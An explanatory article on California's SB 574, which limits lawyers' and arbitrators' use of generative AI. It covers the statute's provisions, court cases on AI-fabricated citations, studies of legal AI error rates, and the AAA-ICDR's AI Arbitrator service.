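# California's law on generative AI use by lawyers and arbitrators (SB 574)

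## What the law says in outline, and whom it governs

Senate Bill 574 (SB 574) is a California statute on how lawyers and arbitrators may use generative artificial intelligence (AI), software such as ChatGPT that writes text or makes images on request. From January 1, 2027, California lawyers may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. They may not enter confidential information into it unless access to that information is restricted. They must take reasonable steps to check what it produces, and they must tell a court when they have used it for a document they submit. A lawyer responsible for a court filing must have personally verified every citation in it. Arbitrators, the private decision-makers whom parties choose in place of a judge, may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI.

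State Senator Thomas Umberg wrote the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026. It became chapter 858 of that year's statutes. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) calls it the first US state statute aimed specifically at lawyers' and arbitrators' use of generative AI. The bill sets no starting date, so it takes effect on January 1, 2027, because most California bills take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them (GovBuddy, *SB 574*, 2026).

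SB 574 has five operative provisions, spread over two of the state's codes.

| Provision | Whom it addresses | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Business and Professions Code § 6068.1 (new) | Lawyers | Bars delegating the practice of law to generative AI; adds duties on confidentiality, accuracy and disclosure |
| Business and Professions Code § 6173 (amended) | Dispute-resolution firms and practitioners with State Bar certification | Gives complaints about them to the State Bar or an organization it approves |
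| Code of Civil Procedure § 128.7 (amended) | Lawyers who file court papers | Bars any citation that a responsible lawyer has not personally verified |
| Code of Civil Procedure § 180 (new) | The Judicial Council | Orders a public review of the standard on judges' use of generative AI |
| Code of Civil Procedure § 1282.1 (new) | Arbitrators | Bars delegating any part of the decision to generative AI, and relying on AI-generated information outside the record without telling the parties first |

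The two provisions for lawyers differ in what triggers them. Under § 6068.1, the ban on delegation applies to every lawyer, while the duties on confidentiality, accuracy and disclosure apply only to lawyers who use generative AI "to assist in the practice of law", a phrase broad enough to cover contracts and advice letters that are never filed in court. The citation rule in § 128.7 applies only to court papers, but it covers every citation in them, whether or not the lawyer used AI.

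Arnold & Porter's *California's New AI Law* (2026), another law firm's guide, treats most of the lawyer provisions as restating existing professional duties. It identifies two significant changes, personal verification of citations and mandatory disclosure to courts. Both § 6068.1 and § 1282.1 open with a clause that preserves the existing duties of competence and diligence and, for arbitrators, the duty of neutrality.

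### Who regulates lawyers in California

The Legislature and the state Supreme Court both have authority over California's lawyers, and the State Bar handles their day-to-day regulation. Every lawyer licensed in California must belong to the State Bar, a public corporation. The Legislature created the State Bar in 1927, but the State Bar describes itself as an arm of the Supreme Court. According to the State Bar of California's *Our Mission*, it licenses nearly 270,000 attorneys and investigates about 16,000 complaints of misconduct and unauthorized practice a year.

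A lawyer's duties can come from rules of professional conduct or from statute. The State Bar drafts the rules, including those on competence and diligence, and they bind lawyers once the Supreme Court approves them, as California Courts' *State Bar of California* explains. The Legislature can also write duties into the State Bar Act, the part of the Business and Professions Code that governs the profession. The Act requires lawyers to keep client confidences "at their own peril", in the words of the Legislative Counsel's digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026). SB 574 also added to the Act, placing § 6068.1 directly after § 6068, which lists many of a lawyer's basic duties.

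Section 6068.1 specifies no penalty, but the State Bar disciplines lawyers for breaking statutes as well as rules, so a breach would presumably go through the ordinary process described in the State Bar of California's *Administrative Regulation & Discipline*. Anyone may file a complaint. The Office of Chief Trial Counsel investigates and, if it finds grounds and cannot settle the matter with the lawyer, takes the case to the State Bar Court, a specialized court with full-time judges. That court can issue a reproval (a formal reprimand) itself, but it can only recommend suspension or disbarment to the Supreme Court, which makes the final decision. Rule 9.3 in the state's court rules on *Admission and Discipline of Attorneys and Review of State Bar Proceedings* (2025) also preserves the Supreme Court's "inherent jurisdiction over the practice of law", a power that does not depend on the State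 Bar's procedures.

The Judicial Council makes policy for the courts. Unlike the State Bar, it does not license or discipline lawyers. Voters created it by constitutional amendment in 1926. The Judicial Council of California's *Judicial Branch Governance* lists 21 voting members: the Chief Justice, who chairs it, 14 judicial officers, four attorneys and one member from each house of the Legislature. The council adopts the California Rules of Court, which govern procedure and administration, and the ethics standards for neutral arbitrators in private cases. The only task SB 574 gives the council is in § 180, which requires it to "publicly revisit, and revise as necessary" its Standard 10.80, an advisory text on judges' use of generative AI. The Legislature set no deadline and did not specify any change.

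### What an arbitrator does

In arbitration, the parties submit their dispute to a neutral person, who reviews the evidence, hears the arguments and issues a decision called an award. A judge does something similar, but as a public official, under formal rules of evidence and subject to appeal. A mediator helps the parties negotiate, but they decide whether to settle and on what terms.

The Judicial Council of California's public guide *You Don't Have to Sue* (2024), whose text dates from 1998, distinguishes private from judicial arbitration. In private arbitration, the parties agree to have their dispute decided outside the courts. The decision is normally binding, so in most cases there can be no trial or appeal afterwards. In judicial arbitration, a court refers a pending case to an arbitrator, and the award binds the parties only if they agree to it. A party who dislikes the award can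 ask for a trial but risks a penalty if the result is no better. Both kinds are attractive because they are fast. An arbitrator may hear in a few hours a case that would take a week to try, largely because the parties can submit documents such as medical bills and business records instead of live testimony.

A binding award is therefore close to a final judgment for the parties. A court can turn it into one, and the loser has normally given up appellate review for legal error. If an arbitrator let software do the reasoning and the software got the law wrong, the loser normally could not appeal the error as they could a trial judge's. Arbitrators also do not need a license. According to the same guide, the law does not require neutrals to hold any particular certificate, though some programs set their own qualifications. Many arbitrators are lawyers or retired judges, but the State Bar has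 no law license to suspend if an arbitrator is neither.

This helps explain why the Legislature put the arbitrators' rule in the California Arbitration Act rather than in the law on lawyers. The Act begins at § 1280 of the Code of Civil Procedure and governs contractual arbitration. It makes a written agreement to arbitrate "valid, enforceable, and irrevocable", with some exceptions. It also covers how arbitrators are chosen, what they must disclose about possible bias, how hearings are conducted, and how a party asks a court to enforce an award or set it aside. The chapter list in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) places the new § 1282.1 among the sections on the conduct of proceedings.

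Section 1282.1 applies to "an arbitrator", not just a "neutral arbitrator", which the Act defines as someone whom the parties choose jointly, whom their own arbitrators choose, or whom a court appoints. Some panels also include arbitrators whom one side picked alone, and on its face the section binds them too.

### What counts as generative AI

SB 574 defines generative AI three times, in identical words, once each for lawyers, court papers and arbitrators. The term covers any AI system that "can generate derived synthetic content", meaning output, including text, images, video and audio, that imitates the structure and characteristics of the system's training data. The Legislature used nearly the same language in a 2024 law, AB 2013. SB 574 does not define "artificial intelligence" itself, but another 2024 law, AB 2885, defines it roughly as a machine-based system that infers from its input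 how to produce outputs.

Because the definition uses the word "can", whether a system meets it depends on what the system is able to do, regardless of how the lawyer uses it. A legal research service with a built-in chatbot meets the definition even if the lawyer uses the service only to find one case, which matters most for the duty to disclose. A plain keyword search that only returns stored decisions presumably falls outside the definition.

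A language model, the type of generative AI that writes text, can produce a convincing citation to a case that does not exist because it learns to write by predicting text. Developers break a very large body of writing into tokens (words or pieces of words) and train the model to predict the next token in a sequence. After a wrong prediction, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model so that the next prediction comes closer. *SB 574* (2026), the bill analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that the finished model writes the same way, one token at a time. Legal citations follow a regular pattern: two party names, a volume number, the abbreviation of a series of law reports, a page and a year. A model trained on many thousands of them can complete the pattern with plausible names and a plausible court, and predicting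 tokens does not involve looking up whether the case exists. False output of this kind is called a hallucination. Real and invented citations come out of the same process and look alike, so a reader can only tell them apart by finding the decision. The Committee used GPT-4, a model from 2023, as its main example, but acknowledged that systems can now draw on databases to improve their accuracy. That makes a wholly invented case less likely, but a model can still misquote or misdescribe a real decision it has retrieved.

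### Who falls outside the main duties

People who represent themselves have no duties under § 6068.1, which binds only attorneys. The new citation rule in § 128.7 does not cover them either, because it requires verification only by "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading". However, an older part of § 128.7 applies to anyone who presents a paper to a court, with or without a lawyer. By presenting it, that person certifies, after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances, that the legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a nonfrivolous argument for changing it. A brief that relies on a fictitious decision could fail that test, whoever signed it.

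SB 574 does not give judges a new duty either. It leaves them under Standard 10.80, which describes throughout what a judicial officer "should" do, and directs only the Judicial Council to review that standard. Judges have begun to use the technology. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the Los Angeles County Superior Court was piloting an AI clerk tool built on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

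Mediators do not appear in § 1282.1, presumably because they have no decision to delegate. A mediator who is also a lawyer remains subject to § 6068.1 when practicing law. The only provision of SB 574 that directly addresses mediators is the amended § 6173, which concerns a voluntary program for the State Bar to certify mediators, arbitrators and the firms that supply them, and is unrelated to AI. Earlier law required the State Bar to confirm that an applicant had its own procedures for handling complaints. Now the State Bar, or a professional organization it approves, will receive and investigate complaints. The proceedings are confidential, but after a decision the State Bar may publish the name of a provider that broke the ethical standards. Mediators objected that handing over records would endanger the confidentiality of their sessions, and the Daily Journal's *Mediators win narrower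 disclosure rules, indigent defense bill advances* (2026) reported that weeks of lobbying had won them tighter limits on disclosure. As enacted, the duty to produce records covers only mediations in which one party had no lawyer. The program was unfinished in mid-2026. The State Bar had taken informal comments until April 28 on its *Proposals to Implement an Alternative Dispute Resolution Certification Program* (2026), and its working group was still meeting in July.

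SB 574 imposes no obligations on the companies that make AI tools. It also imposes none on the institutions that administer arbitrations, except that an institution seeking certification must accept the complaint procedure. If an institution offers an AI service, the ban on delegation therefore applies to the individual arbitrator who uses it.

SB 574 covers some lawyers from outside California. When a court permits an out-of-state lawyer to appear in a single case, rule 9.40(f) of the Rules of Court makes that lawyer subject to California's law on attorney conduct, as a member of the State Bar would be. Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026) therefore advises companies to assume that SB 574 applies to such lawyers. Mayer Brown expects California lawyers' new duties to apply in arbitrations held outside the state as well.

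The reach of the arbitrators' rule is less clear. The California Arbitration Act deals with contractual arbitration, so § 1282.1 probably does not extend to cases that courts refer to judicial arbitration. California also has a separate title for international commercial arbitration, and § 1297.17, as it appears in FindLaw's *California Code, Code of Civil Procedure* (2025), provides that this title "supersedes Sections 1280 to 1284.2" for such cases. The new § 1282.1 falls inside that range, so the ban on delegation, read literally, would not apply to an international commercial arbitration held in Los Angeles or San Francisco. The Legislature may have overlooked the older section when it numbered the new one. Mayer Brown makes no such exception when it advises arbitrators in California proceedings to review their AI practices before January.

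## 2023 to 2025: invented citations and California's first rules

ChatGPT became public in November 2022. Within seven months, a federal judge in New York had fined two lawyers and their firm over a court filing that relied on cases the program had invented. The case, *Mata v. Avianca*, was a personal injury claim against an airline, which had asked the court to dismiss it. The claimant's lawyers turned to ChatGPT for precedents because their research subscription gave them poor access to federal decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such incidents, lists at least six nonexistent decisions in their submission, with quotations and citations of their own.

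When Avianca's lawyers and the court questioned the cases, the claimant's lawyers defended them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith and punished them for defending the fake cases as well as for citing them. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

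*Mata* became the standard reference, but it was not the first such case. The earliest entry in the database is a Brazilian electoral case from April 2023, and a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented person's complaint over fictitious citations eight days before Judge Castel ruled. Professional discipline followed in November 2023, when Colorado suspended a lawyer for a year and a day, with 90 days to serve and the rest on probation. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the lawyer had noticed the fake cases before a hearing, didn't tell the court, and then blamed an intern.

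### The State Bar's guidance of November 2023

California's first response came from the State Bar, whose Standing Committee on Professional Responsibility and Conduct issued *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law* five months after *Mata*. The committee went through lawyers' existing duties and explained how each one applied to the new tools, without writing new rules.

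The State Bar's committee warned that AI output could be false or biased. Lawyers could use it as a starting point but had to "critically review, validate, and correct" both what went into the system and what came out. The committee told lawyers not to enter a client's confidential information into a system that lacked adequate protection. It also said they could not delegate their professional judgment to generative AI or bill by the hour for time the software had saved them. Finally, it warned of a risk particular to these systems, whose confident, human manner of answering encourages people to trust them more than they should. The Senate Judiciary Committee quoted that warning when it took up SB 574.

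The guidance was advisory because it had not gone through the Supreme Court approval that makes a rule of professional conduct binding. A lawyer who ignored it risked discipline only if the same conduct broke an existing rule or statute. It still had some legal effect, because after November 2023 California lawyers could hardly claim not to know about hallucinations. The Court of Appeal used it this way two years later. The State Bar issued newer guidance in 2026.

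### How many cases there have been

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025. He told Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, that he had found little data on hallucinations and wanted to be sure they were an issue. The database lists decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It cannot include fake citations that nobody noticed or that a judge noticed but did not write about.

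In its July 2026 analysis of SB 574, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the database's worldwide total of 1,641 decisions. By November 23, 2026, the total had reached 2,334. In June, when it was about 1,600, The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reported 1,116 in the United States, 173 in Canada and 74 in Australia. Charlotin points out that part of the US lead comes from better access to American court records.

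Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted 11 US entries for 2023, 37 for 2024, 524 for 2025 and 668 for 2026 up to July 27. Of the 524 cases from 2025, only 97 led to a monetary sanction and 59 to a disciplinary referral.

Vaquill downloaded the data on October 12, 2026 and found 1,492 US entries, of which 885 (59%) concerned people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved a lawyer. If California's cases resemble the national ones, SB 574's verification rule does not cover the self-represented people who make up the majority, because it binds only attorneys. Cases involving lawyers have also grown fast, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

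The database's labels are fairly reliable. In October 2025, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) checked the court orders behind 117 US entries tagged as involving lawyers or other legal staff. It removed three entries, two because the person was self-represented and one because it was a duplicate.

Later in 2026 the number of new cases seems to have started to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23. He largely credits better models and tools, and he told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". The fourth-quarter figure will rise, because the quarter had five weeks left and some decisions are added late. The database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and November 23, but only 117 cases dated from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries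 were older decisions. Still, at the same pace the quarter would end at about 200 cases, and it would take a very large number of late additions to reach the second-quarter level.

Fewer decisions also don't necessarily mean fewer errors. Lawyers may be checking more carefully, or judges may have stopped writing about incidents that no longer surprise anyone. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit as observing in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. False quotations are harder to catch than invented cases, because a search will expose an invented case, but checking a quotation requires reading the case it cites.

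Wholly invented cases were nevertheless the most common error in one large sample. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by LawDistrict, a legal services vendor, of 3,609 errors in US cases. Fabricated citations made up 53% of them, misdescriptions of real cases 26% and false quotations 20%. These percentages cover the whole sample, so they could hide a recent shift like the one the Fifth Circuit described.

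The names of fictitious cases also appear in the research services lawyers use to check citations, because a judge who exposes a fake case usually has to name it in the decision. According to the UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Lexis was introducing a notice in mid-2026 at the top of such decisions, warning that some of the citations in them may be invalid.

### How often the tools get the law wrong

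Researchers cannot calculate an AI tool's error rate from court decisions, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were accurate. They have to ask the tool questions and check its answers.

*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues that asked general chatbots about federal court cases. GPT-4 hallucinated on 58% of the questions, and Llama 2, an openly available model from Meta, hallucinated on 88%.

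Legal publishers offered a remedy called retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database of real decisions, then passes the documents it finds to the language model, which writes an answer based on them. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, claimed that its approach avoided hallucinations. Magesh and Surani (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims at Stanford with more than 200 legal questions. They preregistered the test, fixing its design before they saw any results. Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 on the same questions.

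Those percentages include more than invented cases. Magesh and Surani also counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real source that did not support it. Retrieval mainly reduces invented cases, and the search can still return the wrong case. The products have changed a great deal since 2024, so the percentages are now a historical baseline and a poor guide to what a Lexis or Westlaw subscriber gets today.

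The Assembly committee's reasoning, which was based on GPT-4, is also partly out of date. Its basic point about predicting tokens still holds, but lawyers now mostly use systems that can search the web or a case database, work through many steps and check their own drafts. It is unclear whether these abilities have made citations reliable. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not consistently decline. GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

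That seems to conflict with Charlotin's explanation for the fall in cases. Both could be right if the improvement has come mainly from the search and checking built around the models rather than the models themselves. It is also possible that the newest models have improved, as developers have released several stronger ones since GPT-5.1.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested whether AI can catch the errors that AI makes. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, they took 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs, inserted errors modeled on those in real filings, and asked five models to find them. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors when it could act as an agent, looking things up over several steps.

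Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), was only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same pooled counts, they imply a precision of about 41%, so about six in ten alarms were false. All five models had trouble with the subtler kinds of error. Checking was also slow, averaging 15.3 steps per excerpt. Liu and colleagues add that commercial databases keep much of the case law behind a subscription, which puts AI checkers and people without lawyers at a disadvantage. A checker of this quality could help a lawyer decide which citations to read first, but a lawyer who relied on it alone would still file some false ones.

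Tools made for lawyers also appear in the court decisions. Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers name the tool. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name a product sold to lawyers, such as Westlaw, Lexis or CoCounsel. Calculating error rates from these counts would require knowing how many lawyers use each product. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that in October 2026 a federal court was reviewing filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

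### Rule 10.430 and Standard 10.80

In 2025 the Judicial Council addressed the courts' own use of generative AI through Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court, which is binding, and Standard 10.80, a standard of judicial administration that only makes recommendations. *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass senate, head to assembly* (Adams, Klein and colleagues, 2026) describes California as one of the first US court systems to adopt such rules.

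Rule 10.430 requires every court that does not ban generative AI to adopt a policy on its use by December 15, 2025. The policy must cover court staff in all their work, and judges in everything except deciding cases. It must forbid entering confidential information into public AI systems and require people to take reasonable steps to check AI output and correct hallucinations. It must also require disclosure, but only when a work the court provides to the public consists entirely of AI output.

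Standard 10.80 deals with the part that the rule leaves out, the judge's work in deciding cases. A judicial officer who uses generative AI for that work should:

- keep confidential, personal identifying and other nonpublic information out of public AI systems;
- not use AI to discriminate unlawfully;
- take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including material that others prepared, and to correct errors and hallucinations;
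- take reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content;
- consider whether to disclose the use of AI in creating content provided to the public.

The last item is the weakest, since a judge who thinks about disclosure and decides against it has followed the standard. The wording does not explain this choice, but one likely reason is that the council wanted to leave judges discretion over how they reach and write their decisions, which would also explain why it put this part in a standard rather than a rule. A duty to disclose would also have to specify which uses count, since a judge may use AI to find a case, summarize a long record or tidy up a paragraph. Rule 10.430 avoids this problem by requiring disclosure only when AI produced the whole work, and a ruling will rarely meet that test. As a result, a party may never learn that AI helped prepare the decision in its case.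 SB 574 later ordered the council to revisit the standard.

### Noland v. Land of the Free

California's state appellate courts first dealt with invented citations in a published opinion on September 12, 2025, in *Noland v. Land*. Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent and sales representative, had sued the owners of two Los Angeles properties over unpaid wages, commissions and other claims. The trial court ruled against her without a trial, and she appealed. The California Court of Appeal called the appeal unremarkable in most respects and said it would not normally have published the opinion. It published it "as a warning" because the brief by Noland's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, was full of quotations that no court had written.

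Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. The reply brief had many more. Most of the cited cases existed, so the errors were less obvious than those in *Mata*, and checking only whether each case was real would have missed most of them. For example, the brief attributed a passage on repeated motions for summary judgment to *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real decision that does not mention summary judgment. Other real cases did not support the points for which the brief cited them, and a few cases appeared to be invented.

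Before oral argument the court, on its own initiative, ordered Mostafavi to explain why it should not sanction him. He replied that he had not known that generative AI often fabricates legal sources. He said he had written the first drafts himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and checked them for errors with other AI platforms. He admitted that he had not read the enhanced versions before filing them. In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, James Mixon, the managing attorney of the appellate district that decided the case, identifies the other platforms as Claude, Gemini and Grok and concludes that AI cannot verify AI.

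Mostafavi also argued that most of his citations were accurate, that the errors were isolated and that he should be allowed to correct the briefs. The court rejected these arguments. It accepted that he had not meant to deceive anyone, and it saw nothing inherently wrong with using AI in a law practice. But the press and the courts had discussed hallucinations for more than two years, the State Bar had issued its guidance in November 2023, and the notes to California's rule on competence tell lawyers to keep up with the risks of relevant technology. The court also refused to look for real cases that might support the points in the brief, because that was the lawyer's job.

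The court imposed a $10,000 sanction on two grounds. It held that the appeal was frivolous because its arguments had a "negligible legal foundation" and the briefs contained many fabricated citations. It also found that the briefs unreasonably violated rule 8.204(a)(1)(B) of the Rules of Court, which requires a party to support each point with authority where possible. Rule 8.276 lets an appellate court impose sanctions on either ground.

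The court did not base the sanction on § 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, the provision that SB 574 amends. It cited § 128.7 in its survey of the relevant law, next to § 907, the statute on frivolous appeals, and later quoted another court on a violation of the federal equivalent of § 128.7. It also adopted a passage from *Mata* that fits § 128.7 closely, in which Judge Castel reasoned that a fake opinion is not "existing law" and so cannot support a legal argument. McGuireWoods' *California Appellate Court Issues $10K Sanctions in State's First Published Opinion* (2025) also omits § 128.7, though it conflates the two grounds for the sanction by describing the appeal as frivolous "under" rule 8.204. Two months later, in *Schlichter v. Kennedy* (2025), another panel of the California Court of Appeal cited § 128.7 directly, alongside *Noland* and the two court rules, in its order for a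 lawyer to explain his fabricated authorities.

The court called the amount conservative. An earlier decision had put the usual range for frivolous appeals at $6,000 to $12,500 as of 2013, and costs had risen since, but Mostafavi had expressed remorse. The money went to the court to compensate for the time its staff had spent searching for cases that did not exist. He also had to give his client a copy of the opinion, and the clerk had to send one to the State Bar. The court could have dismissed Noland's appeal outright, but nothing indicated that she had known about the fabrications, so it considered her arguments, found them without merit, and ruled against her.

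Her opponents' lawyers asked for all their attorney's fees but received only the ordinary costs of the appeal. The court denied the fees because the lawyers had not alerted it to the fabrications, which they apparently learned of only from its order to Mostafavi, and because they had filed no declaration of what their fees were. A post from the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) treats the first reason as the novel part of the case, since it suggests that a lawyer who fails to check the other side's citations may lose a fee award. That is a fair practical warning, but the court did not say that opposing counsel had a duty to find the fakes, and the missing declaration alone might have been enough to defeat the request.

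Near the start of the opinion, the court wrote that no paper filed in any court should contain a citation, from AI or any other source, that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified". The court presented this as an obvious duty that lawyers already owed their clients and the courts. When Senator Umberg put forward SB 574 in January 2026, the bill repeated the sentence almost word for word as an amendment to § 128.7. Most of the bill's other duties for lawyers came from Standard 10.80, but the bill required what the standard said judges "should" do. That first version kept the standard's disclosure item unchanged, so lawyers, like judges, only had to consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

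## 2025 to mid-2026: generative AI enters arbitration

Opponents and judges found invented citations in court filings by looking them up, and anyone could read the rulings that followed. Far fewer people can make such checks in arbitration, because the proceedings are usually confidential and the parties see the award but not how the arbitrator wrote it. Sarah Reynolds, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), said this makes it unclear how widely arbitrators use AI.

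Surveys don't establish how many arbitrators use generative AI. The American Arbitration Association and its International Centre for Dispute Resolution, which administer arbitrations, surveyed their panelists in 2024 and found that 82% did not use legal AI tools, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *From Today to Tomorrow*. Mondaq's *Setting Standards* cites a Queen Mary University of London survey in which 90% of respondents expected to use AI for research, data analytics and document review. That figure covers people across the field, not just those panelists, and reflects expected rather than current use. The 82% could also include arbitrators who draft awards with ChatGPT, because it isn't specifically a legal AI tool.

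The parties to an arbitration also choose who decides their case, or at least agree on how to choose that person. They may want an engineer's knowledge of concrete or a retired judge's experience with contracts. If software makes the decision, they do not get what they agreed to, even if the decision is correct.

The Federal Arbitration Act (FAA), the 1925 law that makes arbitration agreements enforceable, lets a court set aside (vacate) an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias, misconduct or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government that courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubted that a hallucinated citation alone "would be enough" to vacate an award. An award that cites a fake case might therefore stand, even though a lawyer who cites the same case in a brief risks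 a fine.

### Guidance for arbitrators

Professional bodies wrote guidance on AI for arbitrators before California legislated. The Minnesota State Bar Association's *Guidelines and Considerations for Arbitrators* (2024) discussed a draft guideline against arbitrators delegating "any part of their personal mandate" to an AI tool, particularly their decision-making. SB 574's ban on delegation uses similar wording. In March 2025, the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators published a guideline on AI, and the AAA-ICDR issued guidance to its own arbitrators.

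The AAA-ICDR allows arbitrators to use AI but expects them to reach their own decisions. According to a February 2026 summary by Bloomberg Government, its guidance requires arbitrators and lawyers to exercise independent human judgment, check AI output against trusted sources, and disclose to the parties which tools they use. The disclosure requirement is stricter than California's Standard 10.80, under which judges need only consider disclosure. The AAA-ICDR has also replaced its November 2023 general principles with *The AAAi Standards for Use of AI in ADR*, which cover arbitrators, lawyers and the institutions that administer cases.

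Guidance of this kind has limited force in court because an institution cannot add to the statutory grounds for vacating an award. A party who discovers that an arbitrator ignored the guidance still has to show that the conduct fits one of those grounds.

### How the AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator works

The AAA-ICDR also built a system that drafts awards. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* says this "AI Arbitrator" goes further than the more common AI aids that arbitral institutions had already written guidance on.

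The AAA-ICDR (2025) announced the system on September 17, 2025. It said it had trained the system on more than 1,500 awards from its construction cases and refined it with examples labeled by experts. QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, helped build the system, and construction lawyers and arbitrators from the AAA-ICDR's construction panel gave feedback during testing. The AAA-ICDR (2025) opened the service on November 3 for two-party construction disputes if both sides agreed to use it and to have the case decided on documents, without a hearing.

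The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in the version in effect since February 18, 2026, set out the procedure. The association's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, adds some detail on what the software does between the parties' last filing and the draft award. Together they describe these steps:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The respondent has 10 business days to agree to the process. If the respondent refuses, the association refunds the money, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties had already agreed to that.
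2. The claimant files arguments, evidence and legal authorities, the respondent answers, and the claimant replies. Each has 10 business days. A respondent with a counterclaim pays another $2,500 and gets a final reply.
3. The AI summarizes what each side has filed, and the parties confirm or correct the summaries. It then produces an overview of the case, with a timeline and the key issues, on which the parties can comment for the human arbitrator's benefit.
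4. The AI prepares summaries of the key issues for the human arbitrator to edit, followed by an analysis of each issue, on which the human arbitrator can give feedback.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The draft can include damages, attorney's fees and a division of the costs.
6. The human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites any part of the draft, then signs the award.

The award is due five business days after the deadline for the parties' feedback, so the last three steps normally have to fit into a week. Afterwards, the human arbitrator can correct clerical and arithmetic errors but cannot reconsider the decision.

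The AI also chooses the human arbitrator from the association's national roster. If a party objects on grounds such as bias, the association removes that person and the AI picks another. Parties to an arbitration normally have more control over who decides their dispute than parties to a court case. Here they knowingly give up much of that control, and for a small construction claim they may care more about the price.

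The association describes the AI's role in two ways that are hard to reconcile, and the difference will matter once § 1282.1 is in force. Under rule R-2(c), the parties consent to have the AI Arbitrator "make a preliminary decision in the case", which the human reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalizes. But the association says in the questions and answers on *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* that a human always decides the outcome and that the AI "does not make case decisions on its own".

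Which description is more accurate depends on what the human arbitrator does in practice. An arbitrator who reads the parties' documents and forms a view before comparing it with the draft has decided the case, but one who reads only the AI's summaries and signs the draft because it seems sensible has approved a decision made by software. The rules require diligence and good faith and state that the human arbitrator is appointed to "hear and decide the case", but they don't expressly require the arbitrator to read the original documents before approving the draft.

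A party would struggle to find out which of these happened. The parties do not see the AI's analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they cannot compare the draft with the final version. They also agree in advance not to call the arbitrator or the association's employees to testify in court.

### Results and later extensions

Before the launch, the association's president, Bridget Mary McCormack, projected in an interview that the system would cut the parties' costs by 30% to 50% and the time by 25% to 30%, according to LawNext's *AAA Readies November Launch of AI-Powered Arbitrator for Construction Disputes* (2025). On its product page, the association now claims savings of 35% to 45% in cost, which is within the projected range, and 20% to 25% in time, which is a little below it.

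The association gave Bloomberg Government a more favorable estimate, that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40% to 50%. But the filing periods in the rules add up to 40 business days, or eight weeks, before the feedback stage begins. If the association was counting calendar days, a case can finish in 45 days only when the parties file well before their deadlines.

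None of these figures measures the quality of the decisions. Travers Smith's *AI arbitrators*, a law firm's note written before the launch, pointed out that parties would want to know how often the human arbitrators confirm or overturn the AI's decisions. The association's product page gives neither this rate nor the number of cases. Even a published rate would be hard to interpret, because a high approval rate could mean that the drafts are very good or that the human arbitrators are deferring to them. A better test would have other arbitrators decide the same cases without seeing the drafts, and then compare the results.

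The service grew slowly at first. In *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a presentation from February 16, the AAA-ICDR still listed its initial scope as two-party construction disputes decided on documents. On March 4 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator to give one party a simulated decision. A party could presumably use it to test arguments on much the same system that would later draft the award. In April the law firm Dechert expected the AI Arbitrator to expand to other kinds of disputes later in the year. By early December 2026 the association was also offering it for commercial cases, although its technology chief had originally named insurance disputes between health care payers and providers as the next area.

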